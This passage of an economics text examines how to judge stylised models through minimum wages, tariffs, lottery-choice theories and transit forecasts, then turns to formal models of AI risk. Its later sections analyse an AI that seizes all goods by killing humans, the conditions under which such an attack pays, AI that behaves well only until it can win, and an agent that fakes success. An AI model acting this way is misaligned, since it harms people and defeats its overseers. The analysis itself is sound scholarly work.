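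The as-if defence is therefore half right about these markets. The equilibrium predicts fairly well where prices end up in a repeated double auction, even if the traders aren't maximisers. But the auction's rules are part of the cause. Chamberlin and Smith both handed out cards to students, but the predictions failed when Chamberlin's students bargained in pairs and succeeded when Smith's traded in an open auction. Anyone who applies the model to another market needs some reason to think trading there brings buyers and sellers together about as well as the auction does.

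### Minimum wages

Few labour markets resemble a double auction. Workers apply for jobs one at a time, often without knowing what other employers pay. Economists also don't have cards showing the lowest wage each worker would accept, so they have to compare places where the minimum wage rose with places where it did not.

In the competitive model, the wage is the price of labour. Suppose the restaurants in a town would together employ L workers at an hourly wage of 26 − L/10 dollars, and L people would take those jobs at a wage of 8 + L/10 dollars. The wage settles at $17, with 90 people employed. If the law then requires $19, restaurants want only 70 workers, so 20 people lose their jobs. The number of jobs lost depends on the slope of demand, but when employers compete, a binding minimum wage should never increase employment.

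David Card and Alan Krueger tested this prediction in a 1994 study. In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its at $4.25. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before and after the change, counting each part-time worker as half a full-time one. Average employment per restaurant rose from 20.4 to 21.0 in New Jersey and fell from 23.3 to 21.2 in Pennsylvania. If New Jersey would otherwise have followed Pennsylvania, the higher minimum wage added almost three workers per restaurant.

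The comparison depends on that assumption, and the survey figures were noisy. David Neumark and William Wascher later collected payroll records from restaurants in the two states and found that employment had fallen in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied in 2000 with government payroll data, which showed little effect in either direction. It is therefore doubtful that the law created jobs or that it destroyed many.

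One explanation for such results is monopsony, where an employer has power over wages because workers can't easily go elsewhere. Suppose that a single company owns all the restaurants in the town, and that the two lines are the same as before. To hire more people, the company now has to raise everyone's wage. It employs 60 workers at $14 an hour. A 61st worker would bring in $19.90 an hour, but to attract them the company would have to pay everyone $14.10. The extra 10 cents for each of the other 60 workers adds $6, so the 61st worker would cost $20.10 an hour, which is more than they would bring in.

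Now suppose the law requires a wage of at least $16. The company can no longer lower the wage by hiring fewer people. Eighty people want to work for $16, and each brings in more than that, so the company hires all 80, 20 more than it did without the floor. A floor of $17 would raise employment to 90, as in the competitive town. Raising the floor further would reduce employment, and above $20 the company would employ fewer people than it did without a floor.

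With a $19 minimum wage, both towns have 70 jobs, which is 20 fewer than before in the competitive town and 10 more in the company town. An economist who knows only the demand for workers and the new law therefore can't predict even whether employment will rise or fall. As Rodrik points out, she also has to know whether employers compete.

Economists can avoid picking a model to suit the employment figures by also checking what it predicts about prices. In the simple monopsony model, a restaurant that hires more workers serves more meals and has to lower its prices to sell them. Card and Krueger found that meal prices rose faster in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, though within New Jersey they rose no faster at the restaurants the law affected most than at others. Higher prices and steady or rising employment don't fit either simple model very well.

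Comparing only two states gives weak evidence, because anything else that happened in one of them may distort the comparison. Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer reduced this problem in 2019 by studying 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. They counted jobs at each level of pay. If the minimum rises from $9 to $10, jobs that pay less than $10 should disappear. An equal number of extra jobs should appear at $10 or slightly above if employers raise those workers' pay, but not if they dismiss them.

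Over the five years after a minimum-wage increase, the number of affected jobs changed little. The best estimate was a rise of 2.8%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 3% to a rise of more than 8%. The affected workers' pay rose by about 7%. These results are hard to reconcile with large job losses, but they don't rule out small ones. There was also some evidence of job losses in industries such as manufacturing, where firms compete with rivals in other states and would find it harder to pass on a higher wage to their customers. Most of the increases were moderate, so the results may not apply to a much higher minimum wage.

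In April 2024, California made a larger increase, raising the minimum wage at big fast-food chains from $16 to $20. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer reported in 2025 that fast-food employment in California had fallen by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country between September 2023 and September 2024. After various adjustments, their middle estimate was a loss of 18,000 jobs. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, also writing in 2025, reported that the policy had not reduced employment and had raised menu prices by about 1.5%, or 6 cents on a $4 hamburger.

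The two teams disagree about what would have happened in California without the law. Clemens and his colleagues found that the relative fall grows from 2.7% to 3.2% if they adjust for earlier trends, and further if they compare fast food with other industries. States often differ by two or three percentage points for reasons unrelated to wages, so a reasonable change in the comparison can remove an effect of this size or double it. By either team's estimate, the effect is small compared with the 25% rise in the legal minimum, though many workers already earned more than $16.

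Even an exact figure for California would not show which model is right. A small loss of jobs could mean that employers compete for workers and can't easily manage with fewer, or that employers have power over wages and the state set the minimum wage a little too high. To tell which, we need separate evidence about that power.

José Azar and several colleagues looked for such evidence in retail jobs across the United States. They measured how concentrated job advertisements were among a few employers in each local market, and compared what happened when minimum wages rose. Employment fell where many employers were competing for workers. The losses were smaller where a few employers dominated, and employment appeared to rise in the most concentrated markets. This supports monopsony better than the average effect of a minimum wage could, because the model predicted both that employment might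 rise and where it should. The results also support the competitive model in the markets where its assumptions are closest to true.

### Who pays a tariff

A tariff is a tax on imports, so the two-line model predicts that domestic buyers and foreign sellers will share it, as with the tomato tax, and that the side that responds less to price will pay more. Textbooks add that a very large country might push much of the cost onto foreign sellers, because exporters would struggle to replace such a big customer and may cut their prices to keep it.

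The United States provided a test in 2018 and 2019, when it imposed tariffs on steel, aluminium, washing machines and most goods from China. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers paid almost all of the cost of the 2018 tariffs. Alberto Cavallo, Gita Gopinath and two colleagues estimated that a 20% tariff lowered the price exporters received by only about 1.1%. An American company that had paid $100 for an item would then pay about $118.70 including the tariff, and the exporter would receive $98.90.

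The tariffs of 2025 were higher and covered nearly all of America's trading partners, but the results were similar. In early 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that Americans had borne 94% of the cost in the first eight months of 2025, and that their share had fallen to 86% by November. The Kiel Institute, a German research organisation, examined more than 25 million shipments and put the share at 96%.

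These are shares of the cost at the border, and the effect on shop prices is smaller. If half of a toy's shop price is the cost of importing it, a 10% tariff that the shop passes on in full raises the price by 5%. Shops may also sell old stock first or accept a lower profit for a while. Cavallo and his colleagues found that shop prices of the goods affected in 2018 and 2019 generally rose only modestly, which suggests American retailers were absorbing some of the cost. A small rise in shop prices is therefore not evidence that foreigners are paying.

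Supply and demand can fit these results, but it could also have fit very different ones, so they don't count as a success for the model. If buyers bear 94% of a tariff, the supply slope must be about 16 times the demand slope, and if they bear 86%, about 6 times. A share of 20% or 50% would have implied some other ratio. This is the identification problem again, so an economist who uses the fact that Americans paid to infer that foreign supply is very responsive has not tested the model.

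The split of a tax between buyers and sellers tests the model when the economist measures the slopes of supply and demand independently of that split. The slopes in the tomato market imply that buyers bear 60% of a tax. If she had measured those slopes beforehand, finding that buyers bore 94% would count against the model or against one of her measurements.

Some evidence of this kind from before 2018 did not support the result. Christian Broda, Nuno Limão and David Weinstein estimated in 2008 that even fairly small countries can often lower the prices of their imports by buying less. If so, exporters to a country as large as the United States should have borne a noticeable share of its tariffs. Either those estimates were wrong or they describe adjustments that take longer than a year or two. Evidence from steel gives some support to the second explanation. Amiti and her colleagues found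 that foreign steelmakers hardly changed their prices at first, but about a year later had cut them enough to bear roughly half of the tariff. A prediction about who bears a tariff therefore needs to specify the time period it covers.

Another test doesn't require knowing the slopes. Suppose an exporter has all its costs in its own currency. If that currency becomes 10% more expensive in dollars, the effect on the exporter is much like that of a 10% tariff, because either way American buyers must pay about 10% more for it to earn what it did before. Buyers and the exporter should therefore split both burdens in the same way, whatever the slopes are. Robert Feenstra confirmed this prediction in 1989 for Japanese cars, trucks and motorcycles sold in the United States. But Cavallo and his colleagues found, in data from 2018 and 2019, that changes in exchange rates affected import prices much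 less than tariffs did.

The simplest version of the model fails here, possibly because exporters set their prices in dollars and rarely change them, buy some of their materials in dollars, or expect a currency movement to reverse sooner than a tariff.

### Where the predictions can be trusted

The model predicts prices best, to within a few per cent, in markets where people trade the same good repeatedly, everyone can see the offers, and the supply and demand curves stay still long enough for traders to learn. Outside the laboratory, commodity exchanges probably come closest to these conditions, though their curves move constantly.

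In less orderly markets, we can rely mainly on predictions about direction, and only after checking the assumption behind them. A tariff should raise what importers pay whether or not exporters compete, so this prediction is fairly safe. The direction of a minimum wage's effect on employment depends on whether employers compete for workers, so an economist who predicts job losses without checking is relying on an assumption that is false in some towns. Predicting amounts also requires measuring the slopes of the supply and demand curves, which may change over time and differ between products.

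More studies of average effects are unlikely to settle the debate over minimum wages, because a small average effect fits both models. Economists would learn more by measuring employers' power in each local labor market before the next increase, for example by seeing how many workers leave a company when its pay falls behind its rivals'. They could then publish forecasts of where employment will rise or fall and what will happen to prices, and state which places they will use for comparison. If employment fell just as much in towns with one dominant employer as in towns with many competing employers, that would be strong evidence against the monopsony explanation.

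A similar procedure would work for tariffs. Economists could estimate the slopes for individual products from changes in freight costs or from bad harvests abroad, and use them to forecast how much of the next tariff exporters will bear after three months and after two years. Exporters with few other customers should receive a clearly lower price. If their prices fell no more than other exporters' prices, responsive foreign supply could not be the reason that Americans have paid nearly all of the tariffs.

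## How to tell a useful model from one that is merely simple

In the MobLab classroom markets, prices came within 2% of the equilibrium. To judge how good that is, we would need to know how close a naive guess would have come, and how close anyone could have come with the same information. Even a close fit means little if the model could have fitted almost any prices, or if it works for one group of people but fails for another. Economists have recently found ways to measure each of these, mostly in experiments where people value gambles or play simple games.

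### How much of the possible improvement a model achieves

Someone who correctly predicts 55% of the time whether a share price will rise or fall is doing remarkably well. The same success rate would be hopeless for an astronomer predicting the movement of the Earth. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model with the best predictions anyone could make from the same information. A model's completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that its predictions deliver:

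completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

Suppose a naive guess has an error of 100, the model has an error of 60, and the best possible prediction has an error of 50. The model removes 40 of the 50 points of avoidable error, so it is 80% complete.

The lowest achievable error is usually well above zero, because people who face the same choice often choose differently. A lookup table estimates this error by predicting each person's answer to a question from the average of other people's answers. With enough answers, no rule that uses only the question can do better.

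The first test in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) uses 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who put a value on each of 50 lotteries. One lottery paid 20 Swiss francs with 95% probability and nothing otherwise. Its average payout was 19 francs, but the students valued it at only 15.16 francs on average.

In expected utility theory, a consistent agent chooses as if maximising the probability-weighted value of outcomes. The theory can explain this caution because it allows the second ten francs to matter less to someone than the first ten. In a common version, z francs have a value of z^α, and an α of about 0.185 makes this lottery worth 15.16 francs. But with the same α, a 5% chance of 20 francs would be worth practically nothing, whereas people often pay more than the average winnings for a small chance of a prize.

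Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, also lets people give probabilities too much or too little weight. A probability p counts as

w(p) = ηp^γ / (ηp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) fitted a version in which money has its face value, and estimated η at about 0.7 and γ at about 0.5. With these values, a 95% chance counts as 75% and a 5% chance as 14%. The first lottery is worth 15.06 francs, and a 5% chance of the same prize is worth 2.77 francs, although it pays only 1 franc on average.

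Over all 50 lotteries, the naive guess that people value a lottery at its average payout had a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory reduced the error to 99.67, prospect theory to 67.38 and the lookup table to 65.58. Expected utility theory was therefore 11% complete and prospect theory 95%. An error of 67.38 means that prospect theory typically missed by about 8 francs. The students valued the same lotteries so differently that no rule based on the lotteries alone could do much better. When the researchers sorted the students into three groups by how they had valued a few other lotteries, the best achievable error fell to 55.45.

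Completeness also depends on the naive guess. Einsiedler analysed the 25 lotteries with gains and used the midpoint between the two prizes as the naive guess, which made expected utility theory 62% complete. If we use the average payout instead, the same prediction errors make the theory only 24% complete. Prospect theory scores at least 94% either way. Anyone who quotes a completeness figure should therefore say what the naive guess was.

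The second test uses games that people are playing for the first time. Each player picks one of three actions without knowing what the other will pick. In one of these games, the first action yields 40, 10 or 70, depending on whether the opponent picks the first, second or third action. The second yields 20, 80 or 0, and the third yields 30, 100 or 60. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that some players choose at random and others reason one or more steps ahead. A player who expects the opponent to choose at random picks the third action, which yields about 63 on average. A player who expects the opponent to reason that way picks the first, which yields 70 against the third.

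A random guess is wrong two-thirds of the time. In one set of games, the model was wrong 49% of the time and the lookup table 41%. In another, the model was wrong 44% of the time and the lookup table 34%. The model's completeness was nearly the same in both sets, at 68% and 67%, because the lookup table's error rate was also lower in the second. In games where one action was by far the best reply to a random opponent, the model was 97% complete.

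This success gives little support to the idea that people reason in several steps. In every game, the model predicted the action with the highest average payoff, so a much simpler rule would have made the same predictions.

A model can also have much room to improve even when the best possible predictions are poor. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips, then tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Always forecasting 50% gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and the lookup table reduced this only to 0.2441. The better of two psychological models had an error of 0.2492, which made it about 14% complete, so both models missed most of the predictable pattern in people's mistakes at imitating a coin.

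### How well a model fits invented data

Prospect theory could be 95% complete because it describes people well, or because it is flexible enough to describe almost any behaviour. To find out which, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang tested it on artificial data. They invented 100 sets of answers by choosing the value of each lottery at random, except that the value had to lie between the two prizes and a plainly better lottery could not be worth less than a worse one. They then fitted prospect theory to each set as closely as they could.

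A model's restrictiveness is a measure of how much conceivable data it could not fit:

restrictiveness = average of (model's error / naive error) over the artificial data

If the naive guess has an error of 100 on one set of artificial answers and the fitted model has an error of 30, the ratio for that set is 0.3. A model that can fit everything scores 0, and one that never improves on the naive guess scores 1. The tomato model with freely shifting curves would score 0, because it can reproduce any prices and quantities.

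Prospect theory with three adjustable numbers scored only 0.29, meaning that it was 71% complete on average for imaginary people, compared with 95% for the real students. The difference is evidence that the theory captures something about real choices, but it would have achieved most of that 95% whatever the students had said.

Using a model with few adjustable numbers, or parameters, does not necessarily avoid this problem, because a single parameter can be enough to fit anything. Suppose tomatoes cost $20, $23 and $19 on three successive days. A model with one parameter, θ = 0.202319, can match these prices by predicting that the price on day n is the nth pair of digits after the decimal point. With other values of θ, it can match any record of whole-dollar prices below $100. But it cannot predict tomorrow's price, because nobody knows the next two digits of θ until that price is known.

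The models that economists use are less absurd, but counting their parameters is still a poor way to judge how flexible they are. The table gives results for the lotteries with gains and for the games.

| Model | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries: full prospect theory | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Lotteries: prospect theory with money at face value | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
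| Lotteries: prospect theory with η = 1 | 2 | 84% | 0.43 |
| Lotteries: expected utility theory | 1 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Games: cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 44% | 0.92 |
| Games: noisy reply to a random opponent | 1 | 73% | 0.93 |
| Games: cognitive hierarchy with noisy replies | 2 | 73% | 0.82 |

The scores for games differ from the earlier ones because the models here had to predict how many people would choose each action, which is harder than predicting the most popular one. In the "noisy reply" model, players are more likely to choose actions with higher average payoffs. The chance of choosing an action with average payoff u is proportional to e^(λu). With the estimated λ of 0.02, about 46% of players in the game above would choose the third action, 29% the first and 25% the second.

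Two-parameter models score between 0.43 and 0.82 here. The second version of prospect theory has as many parameters as the third but is more restrictive and more complete. Adding the third parameter to the second version improves completeness by only 4 percentage points and lowers restrictiveness from 0.49 to 0.29, which doesn't seem worthwhile.

The noisy-reply model's 73% is no less impressive than prospect theory's 95% when we compare each with its score on artificial data. The noisy-reply model was only 7% complete on the artificial data, so very little of its success with real players comes from flexibility.

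The result depends on which artificial data the analyst chooses. When Fudenberg, Gao and Liang modestly changed how they drew the random values, the restrictiveness of prospect theory ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. A high score also isn't enough to make a model useful. The rule that everyone values every lottery at its top prize would score high because it fits hardly any artificial data, but it would fit hardly any real data either.

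An economist who wants to predict the choices of a new group doesn't yet have their answers to fit a model to, so she has to take the parameters from earlier studies. Einsiedler measured how well theories do under this condition by drawing parameters at random from ranges based on published estimates and averaging the resulting errors. Prospect theory's completeness fell from 97% to 64%, and expected utility theory's from 62% to 52%. The completeness of a rival theory, in which people dislike outcomes that disappoint them, fell from 63% to 2%, though with a wide margin of error.

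This test is somewhat harsh because it averages the errors of many separate forecasts, and averaging the forecasts first would give a better result. In another way it is slightly too easy, because the published estimates for prospect theory include some from the Zurich students. Still, it shows how much of a theory's success can come from fitting. When Einsiedler instead drew the parameters evenly from the whole permitted range, prospect theory did worse than the midpoint guess. The equations helped little without some knowledge of typical parameters, just as the tomato model gives no figure for the effect of a tax until someone measures the slopes.

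A theory can also describe people's average answers well but the spread of their answers badly. With one set of parameters for everyone, prospect theory was 97% complete for average answers, but only 29% complete when Einsiedler scored it on the whole spread. Letting the parameters differ between people raised the 29% to 89%. An insurer who wants to know how many customers will refuse a policy needs to know the spread rather than the average.

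### How well a model works in a new setting

The tests so far mostly fit a model to some answers and check it against others from the same experiment. A harder test is transfer, which means using a model fitted or tested in one setting to predict in another. Fudenberg and colleagues suggested in 2019 that economic models might transfer better than machine learning models, even where the economic models predicted worse within a single setting.

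*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on lottery valuations from 44 groups of people in 14 papers. It compared expected utility theory and prospect theory with two "black boxes", flexible algorithms that contain no explicit economic theory. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $50, and predicts an average value for each group.

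Within a single group of people, both black boxes predicted better than both economic theories in 38 of the 44 cases, though not by much. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility theory's averaged 1.21 times.

The researchers then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. They divided its error by the smallest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the second group, so a score of 1 means that the transferred method predicted as well as the best method fitted there. Leaving out the best and worst 5% of cases, prospect theory's scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62, and the random forest's from 1.02 to 6.42. The random forest often transferred well, but its bad failures were much worse than prospect theory's.

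The black boxes had trouble mainly when the lotteries changed. In one of the papers, people in 30 countries had valued almost exactly the same lotteries, and there the black boxes transferred about as well as the theories. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that a flexible algorithm learns peculiarities of the first group that the second doesn't share. If all the lotteries in the first group had offered the same pair of prizes, the random forest's error in the second group was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times otherwise.

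An example from the paper shows why. Suppose the only observation is that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this perfectly by adjusting its one parameter, and a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery fits it perfectly too. For a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, the fitted theory predicts a value just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the worst possible payout.

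This is an example of underconstraint, in which the same data fit several models that disagree about new cases. More answers about the first lottery would not help us choose between the theory and the tree. The theory does better because it includes a relationship between lotteries, which the tree could not learn from those answers. If that relationship were wrong, the theory's prediction could be wrong too.

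The comparison used standard algorithms, and in the main test each learned from just one group of people. When the researchers fitted the methods to three groups at a time, the gap shrank. The results therefore don't show how an algorithm would do after learning from hundreds of varied experiments.

### The forecast for San Francisco's railway

While the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was under construction in San Francisco, Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, had to predict how many people would use it. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, before full service began, and interviewed the same people again in 1975.

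McFadden's method describes each way of travelling by features such as cost and travel time. The researcher uses people's choices between cars and buses to estimate how much money they would give up to save time, then applies the same trade-off to the railway. In the simplest model of this kind, each option has a score v, and the chance that someone chooses it is proportional to e^v. If driving scores 0 and the bus −1, 73% of people drive and 27% take the bus. If a train that scores −2 is added, 66.5% drive, 24.5% take the bus and 9% take the train.

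In his account of the project in ACCESS Magazine (2002), McFadden compares the predictions of a model fitted before BART with the choices that commuters made afterwards:

| Journey to work | Actual share | Predicted share | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

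The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden, whose team's motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel," attributed that figure to rough calculations about traffic between zones and some enthusiasm for the railway.

This was an excellent novel prediction, but the figure for BART was probably a little lucky. The same model missed the share of people driving alone by about 4 percentage points and overestimated the share taking the bus by more than a fifth. The simplest version of the model could produce such errors because it assumes that a new train takes the same proportion of travellers from cars as from buses. If trains are more like buses than like cars, the model will forecast too many bus riders. Other mistakes could have had the same effect.

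One success also doesn't show how often such forecasts work. According to ACCESS Magazine, BART's own forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about twice the actual 131,400, and few later forecasts for railways in other American cities came close to actual ridership, even though McFadden's models were publicly available. Optimism among the railways' supporters, rather than bad models, may explain some of those errors. Andrews and colleagues say their method could estimate the likely error of a forecast like McFadden's, but only from a set of similar cases with data from before and after the change.

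### When people adapt to the policy

McFadden's forecast relied on commuters valuing time and money in much the same way after the railway opened as before. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the large statistical models then used to advise governments relied on equations describing how people had behaved under past policies, and that this behavior was much less stable. People choose with the current policy in mind, so a new policy may change the equations as well as the numbers that go into them. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

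The Phillips curve, described earlier, was the standard example. Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point by which inflation exceeds their expectations. For many years, inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, and people always expect 2%. The records then fit this line exactly:

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

An economist could fit the line to half of those years, test it on the other half and find it 100% complete. The line would also be quite restrictive, since most invented records would not lie on a straight line. It implies that a government can reduce unemployment to 4% by accepting 6% inflation, but unemployment returns to 6% once people expect that inflation.

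More data from the old policy would not have revealed the problem, because expectations never changed during those years. As with the lottery and the decision tree, two models fit the same records perfectly but disagree about the new case. To choose between them, the economist has to work out why unemployment fell when inflation rose, and whether that reason will still hold under the new policy.

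Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and constraints, and to work out how their choices would change under a new policy. This helps only if the modelled aims and constraints are roughly right and stay the same. A false account of how people form expectations may predict worse than a simple statistical relationship, especially if people are slow to adapt.

The critique warns about what can happen, so economists still have to find out how much it matters in a particular case. Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was criticising, tested whether people's behaviour had shifted with policy in the 1970s, and they generally attributed that decade's high inflation and unemployment to other causes. If a town raises its tomato tax from $5 to $6, buyers are unlikely to change their habits so much that the old slopes become useless. A permanent $20 tax might lead some growers to plant something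 else, and the old supply curve would then be a poor guide.

### What a theory offers when a black box predicts better

Some researchers think that machine learning will soon improve on the usual theories of choice. Peterson and colleagues, quoted by Andrews and colleagues, wrote in 2021 that large datasets and machine learning offer "enormous potential for uncovering new cognitive and behavioral phenomena". Machine learning can help improve these theories instead of replacing them. A flexible algorithm, like the lookup table, can estimate how well anyone could predict. When it predicts a group of choices much better than the theory does, those choices are a good place to look for a cause the theory leaves out.

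If the new cases will closely resemble the old ones and only the predictions matter, it makes sense to use whatever predicts best. A shop that wants to know next week's sales at its usual prices doesn't need a theory of demand. In the lottery experiments, however, the black boxes had only a small advantage in familiar settings and sometimes failed badly in unfamiliar ones. A user who can't tell in advance how unfamiliar the next case will be may reasonably give up a little accuracy to avoid such failures.

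A simple theory also makes it easier to see what a prediction depends on. With McFadden's model, researchers can see how the prediction changes if the fare doubles or if commuters care more about time than the survey suggested, and they can collect separate evidence about either. They can also use a black box to predict the effect of a higher fare, but if every fare in its data was the same, the prediction will depend on how the algorithm happens to extrapolate.

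Only theories with some record of success have these advantages. A theory that predicts badly in familiar settings and is untested in unfamiliar ones doesn't become more trustworthy because it is simple or because its rival is opaque. In the lottery experiments, researchers knew which methods transferred well because they had results from many groups of people. For a policy or technology with no close precedent, they may have to rely on comparisons with less similar cases and on direct evidence for the model's assumptions.

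### Questions to ask about a stylised model

- How much better does the model predict than a naive guess, and how much better could anyone do with the same information?
- How well would it fit invented data?
- Did its users choose the parameters before or after they saw the results it is supposed to explain?
- Has it worked in other settings, and did those differ from the original one in the same way as the new case does?
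- What has to stay the same for its predictions to hold in the new case, and would anyone have a reason to change it?
- Does a rival model fit the same evidence but predict something different for the new case?
- Which assumptions does the conclusion depend on, according to robustness analysis, and what independent evidence is there for them?

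## Formal arguments that advanced AI would seek power

In a 2023 interview on the podcast EconTalk, the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who warn that AI could cause human extinction to produce a formal model. He said that anyone worried about epidemics or the climate can look at many models, judge them and compare them with data. He thought that after some 20 years of serious discussion about AI and extinction, "there isn't a single model done". *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* collects his remarks and some replies.

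One reader answered that a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith already contained a model. Another thought any model would be "pretense of knowledge", since nobody knows where the technology will lead or what an advanced AI would want. A third built a small simulation in which AI systems become safer for a while, then suddenly much less safe once they can deceive their overseers. This reader said Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

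Carlsmith's argument has six steps: people become able to build powerful AI agents; they have strong incentives to do so; agents with the right aims are much harder to build than agents that merely look good enough to use; some of the faulty agents seek power over people; they end up with all of it; and this is a catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the argument into an interactive model that multiplies the probabilities of six such steps. Giving each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, yields a 26% chance of catastrophe, while giving each a 60% chance yields about 5%. The median estimate among the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report was 9.15%, but their estimates varied enormously.

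Two people can use this arithmetic to find the step on which they disagree, but not to settle who is right, because every input is somebody's judgement. Of the steps, theorists have tried hardest to derive the one about seeking power from something more basic.

### A market in which one trader can kill the others

One reply to Cowen adds a single option to a textbook model of exchange. One of the traders is a superintelligent AI, and before the market opens it can kill all the others and take their goods. Each trader starts with some of every good, trades at market prices and always prefers to have more, and nobody produces anything.

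The AI can never do better than to kill everyone, because it then gets everything that exists, including whatever it could have gotten by trading. At best, trade could leave it equally well off, if trade got it everything it wanted.

The proof is correct, and its author, who wanted sceptics to say which assumption they reject, admits that the mechanism is not subtle. But the result follows entirely from assuming that seizure is possible and has no downside for whoever does it, and nothing in the mathematics is specific to AI. A baker who cared only about goods would also kill everyone if given the same option. Traders in textbook models don't rob each other because those models don't include robbery as an option.

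We can put some of the missing considerations back. Suppose there are 100 units of goods and the AI owns 10. If it leaves people alive, trading with them adds g units to what it has. An attack succeeds with probability p, in which case the AI gets all 100 units, and otherwise it loses everything. The AI expects 100p units from attacking and 10 + g from trading, so attacking pays only if

p > (10 + g)/100

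If trade adds 5 units, the AI attacks when its chance of success is above 15%. If trade adds 40 units, the chance has to be above 50%. If trade adds 90 units or more, the AI never gains by attacking.

The threshold also depends on what the AI values. If extra units matter less to the AI the more it has, so that z units are worth √z, then with g = 5 it attacks only if its chance of success p is above 39%, instead of 15%. If instead the AI dislikes harming people as much as it would dislike losing h units, it attacks only if p is above (15 + h)/100, so it never attacks if h is 85 or more.

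The original conclusion therefore holds if the AI is nearly certain to win, gains little from people and doesn't mind hurting them, but it fails if any one of these assumptions is far enough from the truth. The extended model is more useful than the original because it shows which quantities matter, though nobody has measured them for an advanced AI.

The extended model also shows why good behaviour so far may be weak evidence. Suppose one AI has h = 0, another has h = 85, and g is 5. While an attack has a 5% chance of success, both trade peacefully. If they become capable enough to succeed 40% of the time, only the first attacks. This is another case of underconstraint, because any number of peaceful years at 5% would be consistent with either value of h.

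### A model that takes the risk as an input

Economists have built more conventional models of AI risk, but these may answer a different question from Cowen's. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI may kill everyone and asks how much of its income a society should spend to make this less likely.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, that unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, even if nobody cares about future generations.

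With a risk of 0.5%, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of output. With a risk of 0.1%, the best policy is to spend nothing, because even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations.

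The model shows that people who believe the risk is 1%, and that money can reduce it, should want to spend far more on reducing it than most would guess. It doesn't show whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%, and Jones doesn't claim that it does. His assumption about how much spending reduces the risk is also his own judgement. Anyone who quoted the 15.8% in a policy debate without stating these assumptions would be using the model as one of Pfleiderer's chameleons.

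### Agents that work for somebody else

Economists have also written extensively about principal-agent problems, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims differ and whose work is hard to observe. Relying on an AI seems like a similar problem. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky about how fast AI would improve, argued that this literature gives little reason to expect smarter agents to cause worse trouble.

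A standard example supports him. An employer gains $100 if a project succeeds. It succeeds 80% of the time if the worker makes an effort and 40% of the time otherwise. Effort costs the worker the equivalent of $10, and the employer sees only the result, so she pays a bonus for success. The smallest bonus that makes effort worthwhile is $25, because effort raises the chance of getting it by 40 percentage points. The worker then earns $20 on average for $10 worth of effort. Economists call the extra $10 an agency rent. If the same effort costs a more capable worker only $4, a bonus of $10 is enough and the rent falls to $4.

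In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson considered whether such results transfer to AI and concluded that the literature provides little evidence either way. The models seldom include an agent much more capable than its principal. They usually assume that somebody enforces the contract and that the agent works for pay. Their results also tend to change when details of the model change.

The example has all of these limitations. Suppose the worker can pass off a failure as a success at a cost of $5. With a bonus of $25, he now does best to make no effort and fake the result whenever the project fails, which earns him $22 on average. The employer's average gain falls from $60 to $15. Whether a more capable agent is more or less of a problem therefore depends on whether its ability goes into faking or into the work. The standard model leaves out faking, as well as the possibility that the agent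 empties the employer's bank account, which is closer to what people fear from AI.

Hanson was right that economists have not shown that smarter agents cause more trouble. But economists have mostly studied agents who could not do the most troubling things, so these results are weak evidence that AI will be safe.

### Why an agent might avoid being switched off

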